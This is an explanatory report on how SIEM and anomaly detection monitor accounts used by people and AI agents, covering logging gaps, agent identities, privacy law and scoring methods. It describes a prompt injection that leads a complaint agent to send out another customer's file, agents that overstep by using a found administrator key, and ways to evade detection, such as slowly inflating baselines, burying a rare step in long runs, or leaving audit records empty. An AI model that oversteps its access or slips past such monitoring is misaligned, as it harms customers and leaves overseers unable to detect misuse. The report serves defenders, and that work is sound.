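# What anomaly detection over the activity logs of people and AI agents can and cannot catch

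## How security monitoring of accounts works

Security monitoring of accounts means recording what people and programs do on an organisation's computers and searching those records for signs of harm. An account is the login, key or token under which a person or program acts. Each recorded action, such as signing in or reading a file, is an event, and a log is a stored sequence of events from one source. Monitoring software searches logs in two main ways. Rule-based detection raises an alert when events match a description of bad behaviour that somebody wrote in advance. Anomaly detection compares events with a baseline, a statistical description of normal behaviour, and picks out the unlikely ones, whether or not they are harmful.

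For decades most accounts belonged to people or to programs that did the same few things every day. Now the same systems are also used by AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Agents often work under an employee's login. Their behaviour can change with every task, so a baseline built for people may no longer describe normal activity.

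### From a file read to an alert

Suppose that a support worker's account at an insurance company opens one customer's file at 02:14 on a Tuesday. The customer database records the time, the account, the action, the file, the network address of the request and whether the request succeeded. Nothing in this log entry shows whether the activity was good or bad, and the log contains thousands of similar entries.

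A small collector program forwards the line to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that gathers logs from many sources and runs detections over them. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance on the Australian government's cyber security site, describes the work this involves. The SIEM must first parse each source's format, use one name for each field (one product writes "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress") and convert timestamps to a common time zone. After these steps, it can correlate events, which means joining those that belong to the same activity, such as the file read at 02:14, a login at 02:09 and a password reset the evening before.

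The SIEM runs queries over the combined records, some of them on a schedule, and raises an alert when one matches. The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the human or partly automated team that handles alerts. An analyst there does triage, deciding whether to close the alert, follow it up or escalate it. The analyst might check whether the support worker was on a night shift, whether the login came from the usual laptop, and how many other files the account opened that hour. A phone call may settle it, and *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* advises that security teams need the authority to question staff about what they did. The guidance also warns of "alert fatigue", in which analysts who get too many false alarms (alerts on harmless activity) miss real incidents or reach them late. It considers too many alerts a more common problem than too few, because teams tend to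 collect too much.

In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber traces one alert back to the raw records. Entra is Microsoft's service for managing accounts and logins. In this staged case from May 2026, an AI agent added a new password to the template behind a different group of agents, which let anyone with that password log in as any agent in the group. Graeber needed three logs to reconstruct the event. The audit log contained the action and the account but no network address. A log of requests to Microsoft's programming interface contained the address and the permission that had made the change possible, and the sign-in log confirmed that the account belonged to an agent. The last two logs share an identifier, so they were easy to join. The audit log had no such link, and its entry was timestamped almost a minute after the request, so Graeber had to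 infer the match from the account and the approximate time. Graeber warns that such inferences can always be wrong.

### Rules and baselines on the same event

One rule at the insurance company might raise an alert when a former employee's account opens a customer file. The support worker still works there, so this rule does not flag the read at 02:14. But if the account's baseline is two months of opening about forty files a day, all on weekdays between eight and six, a read at 02:14 is unlikely and the software flags it as an anomaly.

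At eleven in the morning, a former employee's account that nobody closed opens a file it used to open every week. A rule that flags any activity on former employees' accounts catches this immediately, but a comparison with the account's baseline does not, because the access matches its past activity.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) contrasts anomaly detection with "signatures", patterns that correspond to known threats. Its example is a signature for a malicious attachment named "freepics.exe", which an attacker can evade by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". Signatures in this strict sense check one event at a time, so they miss an attack made up of several steps that each look innocent. Rules in a SIEM can also count and combine events, for instance by raising an alert on three failed logins from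 one machine within a minute, but somebody still has to think of the pattern first.

Anomaly detection can catch an attack that nobody has described, which NIST counts as its main benefit, but it first needs a baseline of normal activity. The software builds the baseline by watching typical activity for a training period of days or weeks, and it treats whatever happens in that period as normal, including an intrusion already under way. A large file transfer that maintenance staff run only once a month may fall outside the period and set off an alert when it next happens. A fixed baseline becomes outdated as work changes, while one that updates itself can come to treat an attacker's activity as normal if the attacker increases it slowly enough. NIST adds that analysts often struggle to find out why an anomaly alert fired, and that false alarms are especially common in diverse or fast-changing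 environments. A company whose staff give AI agents many kinds of tasks is such an environment.

In practice organisations use both methods, and a well-configured SIEM applies its rules and its baseline to the same stream of events.

### From mainframe accounting to UEBA

The idea of a baseline goes back at least to *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a report by the consultancy James P. Anderson Co. It proposed using records that mainframe computers kept largely for billing to work out normal ranges for when a user's sessions began, how long they lasted, and which programs and files they touched. An intruder with a stolen password would then appear as extra use, at unusual hours or in unusual amounts. The report also described the method's limits. Session times do not help if a user normally works at any hour of any day. An employee who printed Snoopy calendars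 or took two extra records would probably escape any statistical method, and a user who seized control of the machine could stop the recording and go undetected. Denning (1987) turned the approach into a general model, with statistical profiles of how subjects such as users behave towards objects such as files, and rules for learning those profiles from the records and detecting departures from them. Analysts at the research firm Gartner introduced the term SIEM in 2005, and in 2015 the firm coined UEBA (user and entity behaviour analytics) for software that learns what each account normally does and scores departures from it. "Entity" covers devices, servers and applications as well as people. These products still rely on Denning's hypothesis that misuse shows up as abnormal patterns in the records.

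### Four numbers for judging a detection

The counts below are invented. They describe one detection over a month in which staff and software read 100,000 customer files, and 100 of those reads were harmful.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All events | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful events that raise an alert, here 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise one, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that concern harmful activity, here 80 out of 1,079, or about 7 percent. The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful, here 0.1 percent. Because harmful events are so rare, about thirteen of every fourteen alerts an analyst sees are false, even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

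Published "false positive rates" are not always comparable, because writers use the term in two ways. Some mean the share of alerts that are false, which would be 93 percent in the table, and others mean the share of harmless events that raise an alert, which would be 1 percent. According to NIST, reducing missed attacks usually increases false alarms, and many organisations accept the extra analysis this requires.

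### AI agents and the accounts they use

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as taking in instructions, fetching further information based on them, processing the results, perhaps taking an action, and returning a response. The agent may go back to its tools and data several times before responding. If the support worker asks an agent to deal with a complaint that came in overnight, the agent might read the complaint, open the customer's file, look up past payments and draft a reply. A trace is the ordered record of one such run, including model calls, tool calls and results.

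Most of those steps need an account. A non-human account is a login, key or token used by software rather than a person. Such accounts are much older than AI agents. For example, a nightly backup job has one, and so does a website that fetches prices from a database. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 76 percent of organisations reported growth in the use of non-human accounts.

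One of the three ways an agent can appear in the logs is under a person's login. The customer database may then log the same line whether the support worker or the agent opened the file. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post, reports that it has quickly become common for people to give agents their credentials. It also describes agents that run on an employee's own computer with that employee's permissions and sometimes take actions the employee has not fully understood or agreed to. The analyst's phone call to the employee is then less useful, because the employee may not know what the agent opened.

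When an agent uses a shared service account, a log line shows that software read a file, but not which program read it or for whom. If the agent has its own identity, the analyst can recognise it but still needs a record of the person it was working for. According to Microsoft, Entra's audit log lists an agent's own identity among application accounts, and a user account created for an agent among users. An extra field is meant to mark both as agents.

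Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports how common each arrangement is. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and organisations could report several arrangements. The most common, at 52 percent, was to use the identity of an application or workload, which names a program but may cover several agents inside it. Shared or generic service accounts followed at 43 percent, dedicated agent identities at 36 percent and human users' identities at 31 percent. Only 32 percent said they could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Aembit, a company that sells identity management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the general picture of mixed practice. Common guidance is still being developed.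 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has released a summary of the comments on its concept paper and reviews further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

### Four kinds of harmful activity

Defenders share a public catalogue of what attackers do, called MITRE ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its top level lists tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as getting in (initial access), stealing passwords (credential access), moving to other machines (lateral movement), gathering data (collection) and taking it out of the network (exfiltration). Under each tactic are techniques, the means of achieving that aim, such as logging in with a real user's credentials (Valid Accounts). Security teams label their detections with these techniques to see which parts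 of an attack chain they cover. An attack chain is the linked steps of one intrusion, from first access to final harm. The read at 02:14 could be the collection step of a chain that began with a fraudulent email, or it could be an employee working at night.

ATT&CK describes what adversaries do, but some of the harm a company wants to catch involves no adversary. Four different situations can produce the same entry in the customer database's log, and the amount of evidence available for detecting them varies widely.

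An outsider may be using the support worker's stolen account. James P. Anderson Co. called such an intruder a masquerader and ranked this as the easiest of its internal threats to detect, because the intruder's activity adds to the real user's. The hour, the network address or the number of files accessed is likely to be unusual for the worker.

The support worker may also be copying customer details to sell. In that case the login is genuine, and the job involves opening those files. According to the 1980 report, such a user would not show up as working odd hours, and at best would show up as using more data or computer time than usual. If the worker has sold a few records every week since being hired, the theft is part of their baseline.

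An AI agent may be compromised through prompt injection, in which a language model reads text in data and wrongly follows it as an instruction. The overnight complaint could contain a sentence telling the agent to open another customer's file and send the contents to an outside address. The attacker never logs in, and the agent uses its own permissions. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes compromised agents with excessive permissions approving payments or leaking data while looking legitimate in the audit logs.

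Finally, an agent may overstep while pursuing its own task, with no attacker involved. NIST warns in its blog post that agents with broad instructions can try many routes to a goal, use unexpected tools or data, and delete entire datasets. Even an agent with narrow permissions might find forgotten credentials and use them to widen its access. The post presents these as risks and cites no incidents. At the insurance company, an agent that cannot see the payment history might find an administrator's key in a configuration file and use it to continue. An analyst would have to know what the support worker had asked for to judge whether the agent did wrong, and the database log does not contain the request.

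## What the logs record about people and about AI agents

The customer database does not show whether the support worker or an agent opened the file at 02:14, or what the worker had asked for, but other logs might. Most public information about those logs comes from product documentation, technical standards and law, which describe what a log should contain. Researchers have compared the documentation with real entries in a few cases, and some found entries or fields missing.

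### Four places to record one action

Suppose the agent that handles the overnight complaint runs on a company laptop and uses a language model hosted elsewhere. Software could record this run on the laptop, in the login and cloud services, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or inside the agent.

An endpoint sensor is security software on a laptop or server that records which programs start, which local files they open and which network addresses they contact. If the agent runs a command that copies a local folder, the sensor can record the command even if the agent's own log omits it. But the customer's file is in a remote database, so the sensor may record only an encrypted connection. If the agent runs in a vendor's cloud, a sensor on the laptop records none of its work.

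Login services and cloud applications keep audit logs of the logins they accept and the actions they carry out. These logs cover any agent that uses the service, even if its developer didn't build in any logging. They usually don't include the agent's instructions, and each log covers only its own service. If an agent copies text from a database into an outside website, the database's log shows only a read.

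A tool gateway is a server that agents must go through to use their tools. It can record each call with its arguments and results, and can block a call before it runs. It does not record what the agent does by another route, such as a command run directly on the laptop. A network sensor that cannot decrypt traffic records only the destination, the time and the amount of data.

The agent's own trace can show the worker's request together with the steps that followed, more directly than any other source. But the developer must add code to record the trace, and the trace covers only the steps that pass through that code.

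In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) review 90 studies and compare logging methods by where they record, what they record and how. Most of the methods are built into the agent's software, while others intercept its activity from outside. AgentSight, one of the outside methods, places probes where the computer encrypts its traffic and in the core of the operating system, so it can record both the agent's exchanges with the model and what the agent does to the machine, without changes to the agent. Outside methods need extra work to match an action to the agent and task behind it, and only a few of the surveyed methods combine built-in and outside recording.

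The survey concludes that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence. The 16 logging approaches it compares commonly record inputs, outputs and timings, but it describes only three as recording information about permissions. Records of the links between agents are also incomplete. If the complaint agent hands part of its job to a second agent, the company might have full records of both but no record that one started the other. Some researchers try to fill such gaps afterwards. For example, a system called Watson reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but Wang and colleagues point out that the result is an inference, not something the agent recorded. The survey deals mainly with research systems, so it is weaker evidence about commercial products.

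### Microsoft Defender with Agent 365

Microsoft Defender XDR is a product that detects attacks across an organisation's computers, accounts and cloud services. It gets its data on AI agents through Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing them. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, a guide from the security firm Compass Security, lists the agents it covered in November 2026:

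- agents built with Microsoft's own tools (Copilot Studio, Foundry and Copilot Agent Builder)
- agents from elsewhere whose developers used the Agent 365 software kit
- certain agents that run on employees' computers

Defender's agent monitoring can cover a small agent that one employee built, but it does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the general assistant in Microsoft's office software that the whole staff uses. Copilot's activity is logged in Purview, Microsoft's audit and compliance service, and a company can copy those logs into Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM.

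On employees' computers, Defender's endpoint sensor supported four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. All four have hooks, points where other software can read what the agent is doing. A separate setting inspects the network requests of agents without hooks. Both were available only in Defender's beta channel, and Scalzi advises companies to test them on a few devices first. According to Microsoft, Defender's inventory also lists local agents it discovers on endpoints. A company may therefore know that an agent is installed without having a record of what it does.

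Two companies with the same product can also end up with very different evidence after an incident, because much depends on how they configure it. Defender can inspect each tool call by a Copilot Studio agent before the call runs, but an administrator has to turn this on. By default, real-time protection only audits suspicious actions, and Scalzi recommends adding a rule that blocks them. Another setting controls whether excerpts of users' prompts are stored.

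The records then arrive in several tables in Sentinel, which Microsoft describes as follows.

| Table | Contents |
|---|---|
| UnifiedAgentObservability | Prompts, agent identities, session identifiers, tool calls with their arguments and results, errors |
| CloudAppEvents | Verdicts on whether a prompt looked like an attack |
| CopilotActivity | Use of Microsoft's Copilot assistants |
| SecurityAlert and SecurityIncident | Alerts, and the incidents that group them |

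For agents that companies write themselves, the first table contains only the steps that the agent's code reports, so Microsoft's description of it as a forensic trail of everything an agent performed is too strong. Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts* explains that the code sends Agent 365 a record of each step in a run, and that all the steps share one trace identifier. According to the same page, this data goes to CloudAppEvents in Defender, so an analyst may have to search more than one table for the same run.

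Some of this costs extra. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) states that all Microsoft cloud subscribers get agent identities, a basic inventory and basic usage figures, but threat detection requires an Agent 365 licence. Microsoft says that even discovering individual agents in Defender requires one. Entra Diff's *Licensing Agent Id* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reported in August that the licence is included in the Microsoft 365 E7 plan and is an add-on to E5 and several other plans. Microsoft charges per user, not per agent.

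### OpenTelemetry and a cloud audit log

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for the data software records about its own operation. If agents from different makers used the same field names, a SIEM could combine their traces without separate code for each. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields for a span, the record of one step. Each span must include the name of the operation and the model provider. It should also include the agent's name, identifier and version, and a conversation identifier, when these are available.

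Recording the messages themselves is optional, and the conventions include a warning that messages are likely to contain personal data. By default, a trace shows that the agent called a model and how many tokens (pieces of text) the model processed, but not the text itself. If the overnight complaint contained a prompt injection, the analyst would see the agent read the complaint and then open another customer's file, but would not see the instructions that led it to do so.

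*Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's full list of fields for generative AI, also has no field for the person who delegated the task or for the permission the agent used. A developer can add a user identifier from outside the list, but the list doesn't require one. The standard is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project had made no official release from there by 21 August. Even with a finished format, two systems can use the same structure with different meanings, a problem Wang and colleagues raise in their survey.

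Microsoft's cloud audit log, Purview, has almost the opposite strengths. In another of his staged cases from May 2026, Graeber had an agent send an email about an invoice on behalf of a signed-in employee. The Purview entry records the agent, the employee, the recipient, the subject line, and identifiers for the session and the token (the temporary credential the agent used). It also shows that the agent's request left no copy in the Sent Items folder, where the employee might have noticed it. It does not include the instruction that led the agent to send the email.

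The network address in this entry belonged to Microsoft. Graeber found the real address by using the token and request identifiers to look up the matching entry in the log of requests to Microsoft's programming interface. That entry also listed the token's permissions, including permission to send mail. The agent's name was in the sign-in log. Shared identifiers linked all three logs, unlike in the case of the added password.

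An analyst would want both the cloud logs, which show who delegated the action and what the token allowed, and a trace with message content, which shows what the person asked for. The two records are easy to join only if they share an identifier, and a trace identifier that stays inside the agent's software does not appear in the customer database.

### One file read, three possible actors

The insurance company's database records an account, a time and a file. The table shows what a fuller record of the 02:14 read would contain if the worker opened the file, if an agent opened it through the worker's login, or if the agent used a key it shares with eleven others.

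| Field | Worker | Agent using the worker's login | Agent using a shared key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Worker | Worker | Service account |
| Agent identity | None | Complaint agent | Complaint agent |
| Run identifier | None | This complaint's run | This complaint's run |
| Delegating user | None | Worker | Worker, or none for a scheduled job |
| Permission in force | Worker's role | What both worker and agent may do | Whatever the key allows |

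Only the account is in the database's log, and it separates only the shared key from the other two cases.

An empty agent field would be weak evidence that a person opened the file, because if the worker gave the agent a password, the login service has no agent identity to record. Fields can also be wrong. When the agent in Graeber's earlier case added a password to another group's template, Entra's audit log marked the agent "notAgentic" and left the field for the agent's own template empty, although the sign-in log identified the agent correctly. Agent identities in Entra were still in public preview at the time, so Microsoft may have corrected this since.

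Microsoft says agent sign-ins can appear in any of Entra's four sign-in logs, so an analyst who searches only the log of people's interactive logins will miss some. When an agent has its own user account, a program that fetches the audit log needs an extra setting in its request to get the value that marks the agent as one.

Entra offers a safer way than password sharing for an agent to act for an employee. The employee consents, and the agent then receives a token that names them both. The agent can do only what its own permissions and the employee's role both allow. In the email case, the audit log recorded Graeber's consent about 21 minutes before the agent sent the message. No field explicitly records that an agent acted on someone's behalf, so Graeber had to infer it from two values in the sign-in log, after generating test logins of each type to learn how their entries differ. At the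 insurance company, such a consent record would show that the worker had authorised the agent at some point, but not that the worker had asked it to open this file.

With the shared key, the log shows only that one of twelve agents opened the file. If they all run on the same server, the network address does not distinguish them either. The time narrows it to the agents active at 02:14, which could still be all of them. Giving each agent its own token would solve most of this, and passing the run identifier to the database would connect the read to one task.

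Even agents with separate identities can share a secret. In Entra, for example, a group of agents has a common template, called a blueprint, and only the blueprint has credentials. When the agent in Graeber's earlier case signed in, the log showed a login by the blueprint at 17:39:27 and a token for the individual agent one second later. An analyst can see which agent identity made each request, but the log doesn't prove which program was using that identity, because any program with the blueprint's secret could have obtained the token.

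The permissions may have changed by the time anyone investigates. According to Microsoft, Defender's inventory keeps repeated snapshots of each agent's settings, including its tools and access controls. An analyst could look up the snapshot closest to the read, although it would not show a change made between two snapshots.

### The 2025 gap in Copilot's audit log

In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without Microsoft's audit log showing that it had accessed the file. Korman's account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, explains that a user could cause the gap deliberately by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. According to Korman, this worked on any file, including those the user had never opened through Copilot.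 An employee who planned to quit and take company documents could have read them this way without the usual record of access appearing in the log.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the fault was in the contents of the audit record for files stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service. heise online's *AI assistant* likewise reports that the request produced an empty log entry. An analyst could therefore have seen that somebody used Copilot, but not which document it read.

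Korman reported the problem on 4 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft said a full fix would be out on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", but did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. According to Pistachio, this was because Microsoft would install the fix itself and customers did not need to do anything. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to inform customers.

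Korman objected that the fix did nothing for logs already written. A company that had used Copilot before 18 August might have incomplete records and not know it, which matters if it needs those records for a lawsuit or to show that it protected patients' data. An update to the post adds that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Korman is the only source here for Microsoft's side of the exchange. Microsoft's fix is good evidence that the flaw existed, but the number of unrecorded reads is unknown.

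Neither rules nor baselines can detect an event that is missing from the log. A company can also miss Copilot's reads when logging works as intended because, according to Pistachio, they appear as Copilot interactions and not as ordinary file access. A detection that counts the files each employee opens would undercount for anyone who reads through Copilot, unless it included both types of record.

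Another gap, found by Datadog Security Labs, was that some changes to agent settings in Copilot Studio produced no log entries, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. A security team that relied only on the documentation would have written detections for events that were never logged.

### Cost, retention and access

Companies also leave some records out or delete them early, partly because of storage costs. Microsoft describes Sentinel's analytics tier, which supports fast searches and real-time detection, as expensive for large volumes of logs. It introduced a much cheaper "data lake" tier for bulk data and long-term storage. Full agent traces are bulky because they can include every prompt and tool result. A company that keeps them only in the cheaper tier can still use them to investigate an incident, but it can't use their detail for real-time detection.

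Retention periods can be short. Microsoft says Agent 365 stores its observability data for 30 days. Charbel Nemnom's *Effective Tips To Manage Microsoft Defender XDR Tables* gives the same period for searching Defender's own tables, unless the company also sends the data to Sentinel. If the insurance company discovered a theft after six weeks, the trace of the agent's run could be gone while the database's log still showed the read. Thirty days is also too short for a two-month baseline like the support worker's.

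Some records never reach the company. If an employee pastes a customer's file into an agent on an outside website, using a personal account, the vendor holds the trace. The company's network sensor records an encrypted connection and its size. Companies can decrypt staff traffic at a gateway, but they then also collect private messages, so privacy law applies.

### Privacy law and monitoring at work

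In the European Union, logs that identify employees are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An employer needs a legal basis to collect them, must tell staff about the collection, and may not collect more data or keep it longer than its purpose requires. Security is a legitimate purpose, but it does not justify recording everything. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee whose employer had read his private messages. It said they should have checked, among other things, whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring would go and whether the employer could have used less intrusive means.

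Agent traces make this balance harder to strike. A worker may mention an illness when asking an agent to reschedule meetings, and the trace of an agent handling a complaint may contain a customer's medical history. A company that records everything an agent does for an employee also records much of that employee's working day. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft deliberately limited its main audit log to metadata, such as who used Copilot and when. Analysts have to get the prompts through a separate tool for legal and compliance searches. This protects staff from casual reading of their prompts, but it keeps the text of a prompt injection out of the log that a SIEM usually collects.

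### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the company that supplies it (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to monitor it. The article lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, so it does not expressly require logs to record an agent's identity, the user who delegated to it or the permission in force.

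Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system's operation and keep any logs it generates that they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

These duties would probably apply to an agent that sets prices for individual customers' health insurance, a use that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, but not to one that drafts replies to complaints. The annex also lists systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so software that scores employees' activity could itself be high-risk if an employer bought it to assess staff, although the classification depends on the software's intended purpose.

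None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The part of the Act that contains both articles will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that other high-risk deadlines move to 2028. A company that plans to rely on Agent 365's traces for an Annex III system will need to store copies elsewhere by December 2027, because Microsoft keeps them for only 30 days, not the required six months.

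## How unusual events are scored and linked into attack chains

Once the logs are in the SIEM, software must reduce millions of entries to the few alerts a team can read. Scoring rates how unlikely an event, or a day of an account's activity, is under the baseline. Linking groups related events, so that several slightly odd ones can together trigger an alert. Neither step measures harm directly, and many rare events are harmless.

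### Standard scores and surprisal

For a count, such as the number of files an account opens in a day, the usual choice is the standard score:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is today's count, and the mean and standard deviation come from the baseline period. The standard deviation measures how much the count normally varies from day to day. A z of 3 means today's count is three standard deviations above the mean.

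Suppose the support worker at the insurance company reads an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10. The complaint agent averages 400 a day with a standard deviation of 300, because it works for many employees and some of them give it large batch jobs. A thief uses one of these accounts and brings its total for the day to 1,000 files. The z-score is (1,000 − 40) / 10 = 96 if it is the worker's account, but (1,000 − 400) / 300 = 2 if it is the agent's.

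With an alert threshold of 3, the company would catch the theft on the worker's account but miss it on the agent's, because the worker's account reaches the threshold at 70 files a day and the agent's only at 1,300. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch both but cause more false alarms. If the counts follow a bell curve, a harmless day scores 2 or more about 2.3 percent of the time, so twelve such agents would produce about two false alarms a week.

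The bell curve also fits the agent's file counts poorly. With these figures, it predicts a negative number of files on 9 percent of days. Counts like these tend to be small on many days and huge on a few, so an analyst might score the logarithm of the count instead, or count how many past days were busier.

Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide to finding anomalies in the logs of the company's business software, applies the standard score to an invented employee who steals data before joining another firm. Her account views an average of 99 rows of data a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44. On the day of the theft it views 4,151, which gives a z of about 111. The guide's sample code handles accounts with too little history separately, since a mean from three days of work is unreliable. It also sets the score to zero whenever the standard deviation is zero, to avoid dividing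 by zero. A backup job that reads exactly 500 rows every night would therefore score zero on the night it read a million, and only another check could catch it.

Salesforce expects more activity at the end of each quarter and less at weekends, so a single average for the whole year would raise alerts during ordinary busy periods. The guide suggests a forecasting model that learns weekly, monthly and yearly patterns and predicts a range for each hour's count. The software then compares the actual count with that range.

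Many log fields record something other than a count, such as the country a login comes from or the hour of a read. The software can estimate the probability p of such a value and calculate its surprisal, −log2 p, in bits. A value that appears half the time has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that appears once in 1,024 times has a surprisal of 10 bits.

The support worker's two-month baseline contains about 1,720 reads, all between eight in the morning and six in the evening. If a tenth of them fall between ten and eleven, a read in that hour has a surprisal of 3.3 bits. None fall between two and three at night, so the estimated probability of a read in that hour would be zero and its surprisal infinite. A common fix is to add one to the count for each of the 24 hours. A read at 02:14 then has a probability of 1 in 1,744 and a surprisal of 10.8 bits.

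Surprisals can be added when the underlying facts are independent. If the read also came from a network address with a surprisal of 8 bits, the total would be 18.8 bits. But when an employee works late from a hotel abroad, the unusual hour and the unusual address have the same innocent cause, so adding their surprisals overstates how unlikely the event was.

### Peer groups

A file read at 02:14 is unusual for someone who has always worked days, but less so if they have just joined the night team and five colleagues are opening files at the same hour. Comparing people with their peers accounts for this, and it also gives the software a baseline for new employees who have no history.

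Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, compares an action with the user's own past, with the user's peers and with the whole organisation. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, it ranks up to 20 peers for each user based on shared security groups, mailing lists and other factors. It gives smaller groups more weight, using a method called TF-IDF. In the textbook version, a group's weight grows with log2(N/n), where N is the number of employees and n is the number of members. In a company of 3,000, the all-staff mailing list has a weight of zero and a six-person night team has a weight of about 9.

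Microsoft looks back 180 days to decide whether a user is opening a resource for the first time, 90 days for a new country and 30 for a new browser, but only 10 days to decide whether something is uncommon for that user. The output includes a score from 0 to 10 and a set of true-or-false flags. Analysts can combine the flags in a query, for example to find failed logins from a country that is new for the user and uncommon among the user's peers. Microsoft calls this "binary feature stacking". Combining flags is cruder than using a numerical score, but an analyst can see at once why an event matched.

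It's less clear who an agent's peers are. Agents are rarely on mailing lists, so the natural group would be other agents built from the same template or doing the same job. Unlike most human teams, the agents in such a group may all change their behaviour on the same day if the same malicious text reaches them, in which case none will stand out from the others.

### Sequence models

Some attacks consist of ordinary actions in an unusual order. The complaint agent opens customers' files and sends many emails all day, so neither action scores highly. But it might be very rare for the agent to email an outside address right after opening a file, without looking up a payment or writing a draft in between.

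A sequence model estimates the probability of each event given the ones before it. The surprisal of a whole run is then the sum over its steps:

S = −Σ log2 p(event t | events 1 to t − 1)

If the agent looks up payments after 80 percent of file reads, that step adds 0.3 bits to the anomaly score. If it emails an outside address after one in 1,000 file reads, that step adds 10 bits.

Adding up the surprisal of every step makes long runs look more unusual than they are. A harmless run of 200 steps at 0.3 bits each totals 60 bits, while a four-step run that contains the strange email totals about 11. Dividing by the number of steps ranks them correctly, at 0.3 and 2.7 bits per step. But an attacker can then hide the email in a run of 200 steps, where it would raise the average only from 0.3 to 0.35. Scoring only the most surprising step, or a short window of steps, avoids this but causes more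 false alarms.

Before a model can learn the order of events, the software usually has to convert each log message into a type of event. This step, called log parsing, turns "user 4417 opened file 90213" into "user opened file" plus two parameters. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviewed 145 papers that apply language models to software logs, and parsing and anomaly detection together made up about two-thirds of the work. Older methods rely heavily on fixed templates, which break when an update changes the wording of a message. A language model can often recognise that two differently worded messages mean the same thing, but it costs more, responds more slowly and can only take in a limited amount of text at once.

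### Accumulated risk scores

A single odd event rarely justifies alerting an analyst, so many SIEMs give each one a few points and check for more odd events involving the same user or machine.

In Splunk's SIEM, Enterprise Security, a detection can write a low-scored finding to a shared index without alerting anyone. Analysts can multiply the score, for example by 1.5 for an administrator whose account could do more damage. By default, one rule Splunk supplies adds up the scores for each user or system over 24 hours and fires when the total exceeds 100. Another doesn't use the scores and fires when the findings for one user or system over seven days cover at least three ATT&CK tactics and come from at least four sources.

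How high a slow attack scores depends on the length of the window. An intruder who causes one 30-point finding every other day never gets near 100 points in 24 hours. The system in Elastic's *Entity risk scoring* uses 30 days of alerts, which gives the points from a slow attack more time to add up. Points from harmless oddities also have more time to add up, and a busy administrator may produce many of these in a month.

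Simply adding up scores can also count one action several times. In Salesforce's hypothetical example, the employee's few minutes of copying trigger four findings: too many rows (10 points out of 10), broader views than usual (8), too many requests in a minute (8) and a type of record she had never opened (7). Salesforce recommends merging them into one weighted total, with each company choosing its own weights.

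Google Cloud limits the effect differently. It scores a user or machine by taking the highest score of any single finding and adding a fraction, often 0.2, of the sum of the other findings' scores. Many trivial findings can still raise the total, but by much less than if their scores were added in full.

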